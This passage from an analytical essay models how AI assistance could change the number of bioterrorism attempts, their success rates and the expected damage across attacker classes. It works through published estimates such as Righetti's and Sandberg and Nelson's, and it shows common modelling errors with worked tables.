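| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Some people who could make the virus in a laboratory would fail for practical reasons outside it. After adjusting for this, the model estimates that 89,000 people could succeed today and 981,000 could with AI. It assumes that 20% of releases cause an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths. With AI, the estimated annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

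The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to classes that rarely try. The main source of the risk also shifts from the PhDs to STEM graduates. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates shows that the PhDs contribute over 70% of the risk today. With AI, they would contribute only about 20%, and STEM graduates about 60%.

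Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's. Because they had read his reasoning first, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

Righetti used the same damage estimate for every class. The reviewers thought that the chance of a release becoming an epidemic would differ between classes. That seems more realistic, because an expert can probably make a more reliable weapon than a beginner, even if both succeed in the laboratory.

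### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a more abstract model to ask which attackers are most likely to cause a biological disaster. In the model, attackers' power, meaning their resources and ability, follows a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones. An attacker has to pass a series of steps, and the chance of passing each one follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak attackers before rising steeply with power.

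According to *Who Should We Fear More*, a disaster would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers.

A calculation shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose each of 200 novices has a 30% chance of passing any given step, and each of two groups has an 80% chance.

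| Number of steps | Expected successes, novices | Expected successes, groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.34 |

If an AI system took over four of eight steps completely, novices' share of the successes would rise from 4% to 66%. The shift is milder in the four-class example, where groups and states produce 56% of the successes without AI and 35% with it.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) replied that for the most destructive biological agents, one step is so much harder than the others that only well-resourced attackers who intend harm can succeed. He doesn't expect AI to make that step easier. He also says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that weak attackers pose most of the danger, but in their abstract they say this only about cases with fewer steps.

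*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from non-state attackers, because many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Montague's argument is about new agents with global consequences, while Righetti's estimate is about known viruses and counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. AI could help novices cause such an epidemic even if new agents with global consequences remain out of their reach. An analyst should therefore define the outcome before deciding which attacker classes matter.

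### New entrants

The example so far assumes that AI changes how often attackers succeed but not how many people try. Suppose the AI system also attracts another 200 novices a year. Expected successes among the 400 novices rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the total for all classes rises from 0.615 to 0.815. The newcomers wouldn't have tried without AI, so their 0.2 expected successes are all added risk. Novices' share of the rise in successes grows from 52% to 70%.

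Newcomers should have their own row in the calculation, because they may differ from people who would have tried anyway. If they were less committed and succeeded half as often, they would add 0.1 successes. Some might otherwise have committed another crime, such as a bombing. To estimate the net effect on society, the analyst would subtract the harm those crimes would have caused.

The doubling in this example resembles Righetti's assumption about STEM graduates. He doubled their attempt rate when their laboratory success rose elevenfold, reasoning that people are more willing to try something they expect to work. He also doubled the rate for people without STEM degrees. On his central estimates, these two changes account for about 40% of the total risk with AI.

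### Novices who perform like experts

An analyst can easily count a novice twice if AI makes that person as capable as a skilled individual. Suppose AI helps only 18 of the original 200 novices, but raises their success rate to 1%, the same as skilled individuals with AI. The expected number of successes is 0.18 for those 18 and 0.018 for the other 182, which adds up to almost the 0.2 in the original table. The analyst could record this in three ways.

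| Method | Novices | Skilled individuals | Total, all four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 18 in the novice class | 200 × 0.1% = 0.2 | 20 × 1% = 0.2 | 0.615 |
| Move them to the skilled class | 182 × 0.01% = 0.018 | 38 × 1% = 0.38 | 0.613 |
| Count them in both | 200 × 0.1% = 0.2 | 38 × 1% = 0.38 | 0.795 |

Counting the same attempts in both classes overstates the rise in successes by about half. The analyst can catch this mistake by adding up the attempts across classes. The total should still be 222.1, plus any attempts by new entrants, but double counting raises it to 240.1.

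As with the earlier choice of classes, it is best to keep the 18 attackers in the novice class. Moving them to the expert class triples the damage assigned to each of their successes, which adds 0.36 to the total. The higher damage may be correct if AI makes their attacks as destructive as an expert's, but then it is clearer to leave them in the novice class and raise that class's average damage per success with AI.

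### Carrying uncertainty through the sum

Every input in the example should have a range. Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their central values, is one way to see which range matters most. The ranges below are invented, and the central estimate of the rise in damage is 1.58.

| Input | Range | Rise in total damage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups' success with AI | 5% to 15% | 0.98 to 2.98 | 2.00 |
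| States' success with AI | 50% to 65% | 1.08 to 2.58 | 1.50 |
| State attempts per year | 0.03 to 0.3 | 1.23 to 2.58 | 1.35 |
| Novices' success with AI | 0.05% to 0.5% | 1.48 to 2.38 | 0.90 |
| Skilled individuals' success with AI | 0.7% to 2% | 1.40 to 2.18 | 0.78 |
| Novice attempts per year | 50 to 800 | 1.45 to 2.12 | 0.68 |

A perfect measurement of groups' success with AI would narrow the estimate of damage most. For the number of successes, measuring novices' success with AI would help most, because the range of plausible values for novices changes the total by 0.9 successes, compared with 0.2 for groups.

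Real studies only narrow a range, so it helps to estimate how much each one could narrow the damage estimate. Suppose a study of hired professional teams could narrow the range for groups to 6% to 12%, and a large trial could narrow the range for novices to 0.07% to 0.25%. The team study would reduce the width of the damage estimate by 0.8, and the novice trial would reduce it by 0.54. The team study is therefore more useful here, even though it leaves more uncertainty about its own subject. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest using risk models to find where further evaluations would help most.

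Errors can also affect several classes at once. If testers fail to get the best performance from an AI system, they will probably underestimate how much it helps everyone. Suppose the standard deviation of each class's rise in damage is as large as the rise itself: 0.18, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{0.18^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.86$$

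If they all have the same cause and move together, it is 1.58, nearly twice as large. A simulation can allow for this by drawing the AI system's capability once per run and using that value for all four classes.

The analyst should add whole distributions rather than central estimates. Righetti's central estimates of the annual chance of an attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others, but his combined estimate is 1%, twice their sum. The combined estimate can be higher because the ranges are very lopsided (0.02% to 6% for PhDs, for example), so in many simulated runs at least one class is far above its central estimate.

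Uncertainty also grows as the calculation moves from capability to harm. Estimates from Righetti's reviewers spanned about a factor of 10 for the total number of people capable of making the virus, a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Attempts, success and damage affect each other

The sum treats attempts, success and damage as separate numbers. One critic of SaferAI's cyber models objected that these quantities influence each other. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more people will attempt it. Defenders who lose enough money will improve their security, and the easiest targets may run out. The critic suggested describing the AI system to experts and asking them to estimate the total damage directly, because they can take these effects into account.

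SaferAI's researchers agree that treating attempts and defences as fixed is a serious weakness, but they doubt that asking experts for a total would work better. Experts told them that narrow questions are easier to answer, and experts who estimate a total may each be imagining a different scenario. The researchers also cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but acknowledge that the findings may not apply to AI risk. A model could include links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate more numbers, and bad estimates might outweigh the benefit.

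The critic replied that experts who agree on the parts but not the total must disagree about how to combine the parts. If so, calculating the total from the parts hides that disagreement in the analyst's choice of model.

The four-class example shows how much these links could matter. If attempts in each class rise in proportion to success, novices, who become ten times as successful, make 2,000 attempts a year, while states make only 0.11. A separate assumption is that defenders respond to AI by reducing every class's success by a fifth.

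| Assumption | Expected successes | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.27 | 6.3 |
| AI, with fixed attempts and defences | 0.62 | 7.9 |
| AI, with more attempts | 2.72 | 11.8 |
| AI, with better defences | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| AI, with both | 1.74 | 7.6 |

Better defences alone cancel all of the added damage. With both responses, the damage is close to the original estimate, but only because two large effects offset each other. Expected successes are nearly three times the original estimate.

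The critic is therefore right that these links can matter more than small errors in the success rates. Leaving them out amounts to estimating that attackers and defenders won't respond at all. But an expert asked only for the total could correctly estimate the damage at 7.6 without revealing that novices now cause 74% of the successes.

Attempts probably respond less strongly than this for terrorism, where profit isn't the main motive. Righetti assumes that attempts double when success rises elevenfold, which is much weaker than a proportional response. The combined effect can still be large. In his model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. They exceed 100,000 if both rise.

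Attackers can also change their targets. Suppose groups with AI attack two kinds of company equally often, and succeed 4% of the time against one and 12% against the other. Their average success rate is 8%, as in the example. If they learn to attack only the easier kind, the same two attempts a year produce 0.24 expected successes instead of 0.16.

An analyst can ask experts how attempts and defences would change at several levels of attacker success, then calculate the total for each answer. Asking the experts for the total directly is also a sensible check. In a similar check, Righetti showed reviewers the result of their own inputs and let them give a different overall estimate. Several reviewers gave one, but the model still approximated the group's views well. Seeing the model's answer first may have influenced them, so a better test would ask half of the experts for the total before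 they saw any model. SaferAI's researchers also hope to use both methods and compare the results.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Some mistakes are easy to spot once the classes are in a table:

- The analyst applies one class's trial to everyone. Adding the novices' gain of 0.09 percentage points to every class in the example gives a rise in damage of 0.26 instead of 1.58. Multiplying every baseline by ten, as for novices, gives states a success rate of 500%.
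- Resources count twice. If the groups' 8% success rate already assumes five people working in parallel, treating those people as five separate attempts raises expected successes from 0.16 to 0.8.
- A curve extends far beyond the data. In the earlier example based on an eight-week trial, the choice of ceiling changed the estimate for a full year by a factor of eight. The same uncertainty here could put novices with AI anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 expected successes.
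- A class is missing. Leaving groups and states out of the example removes 70% of the rise in damage. Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson that makes this complaint about current work on biological risk. They argue that the focus on lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti's estimate also excludes those attackers, but he says so and suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk.
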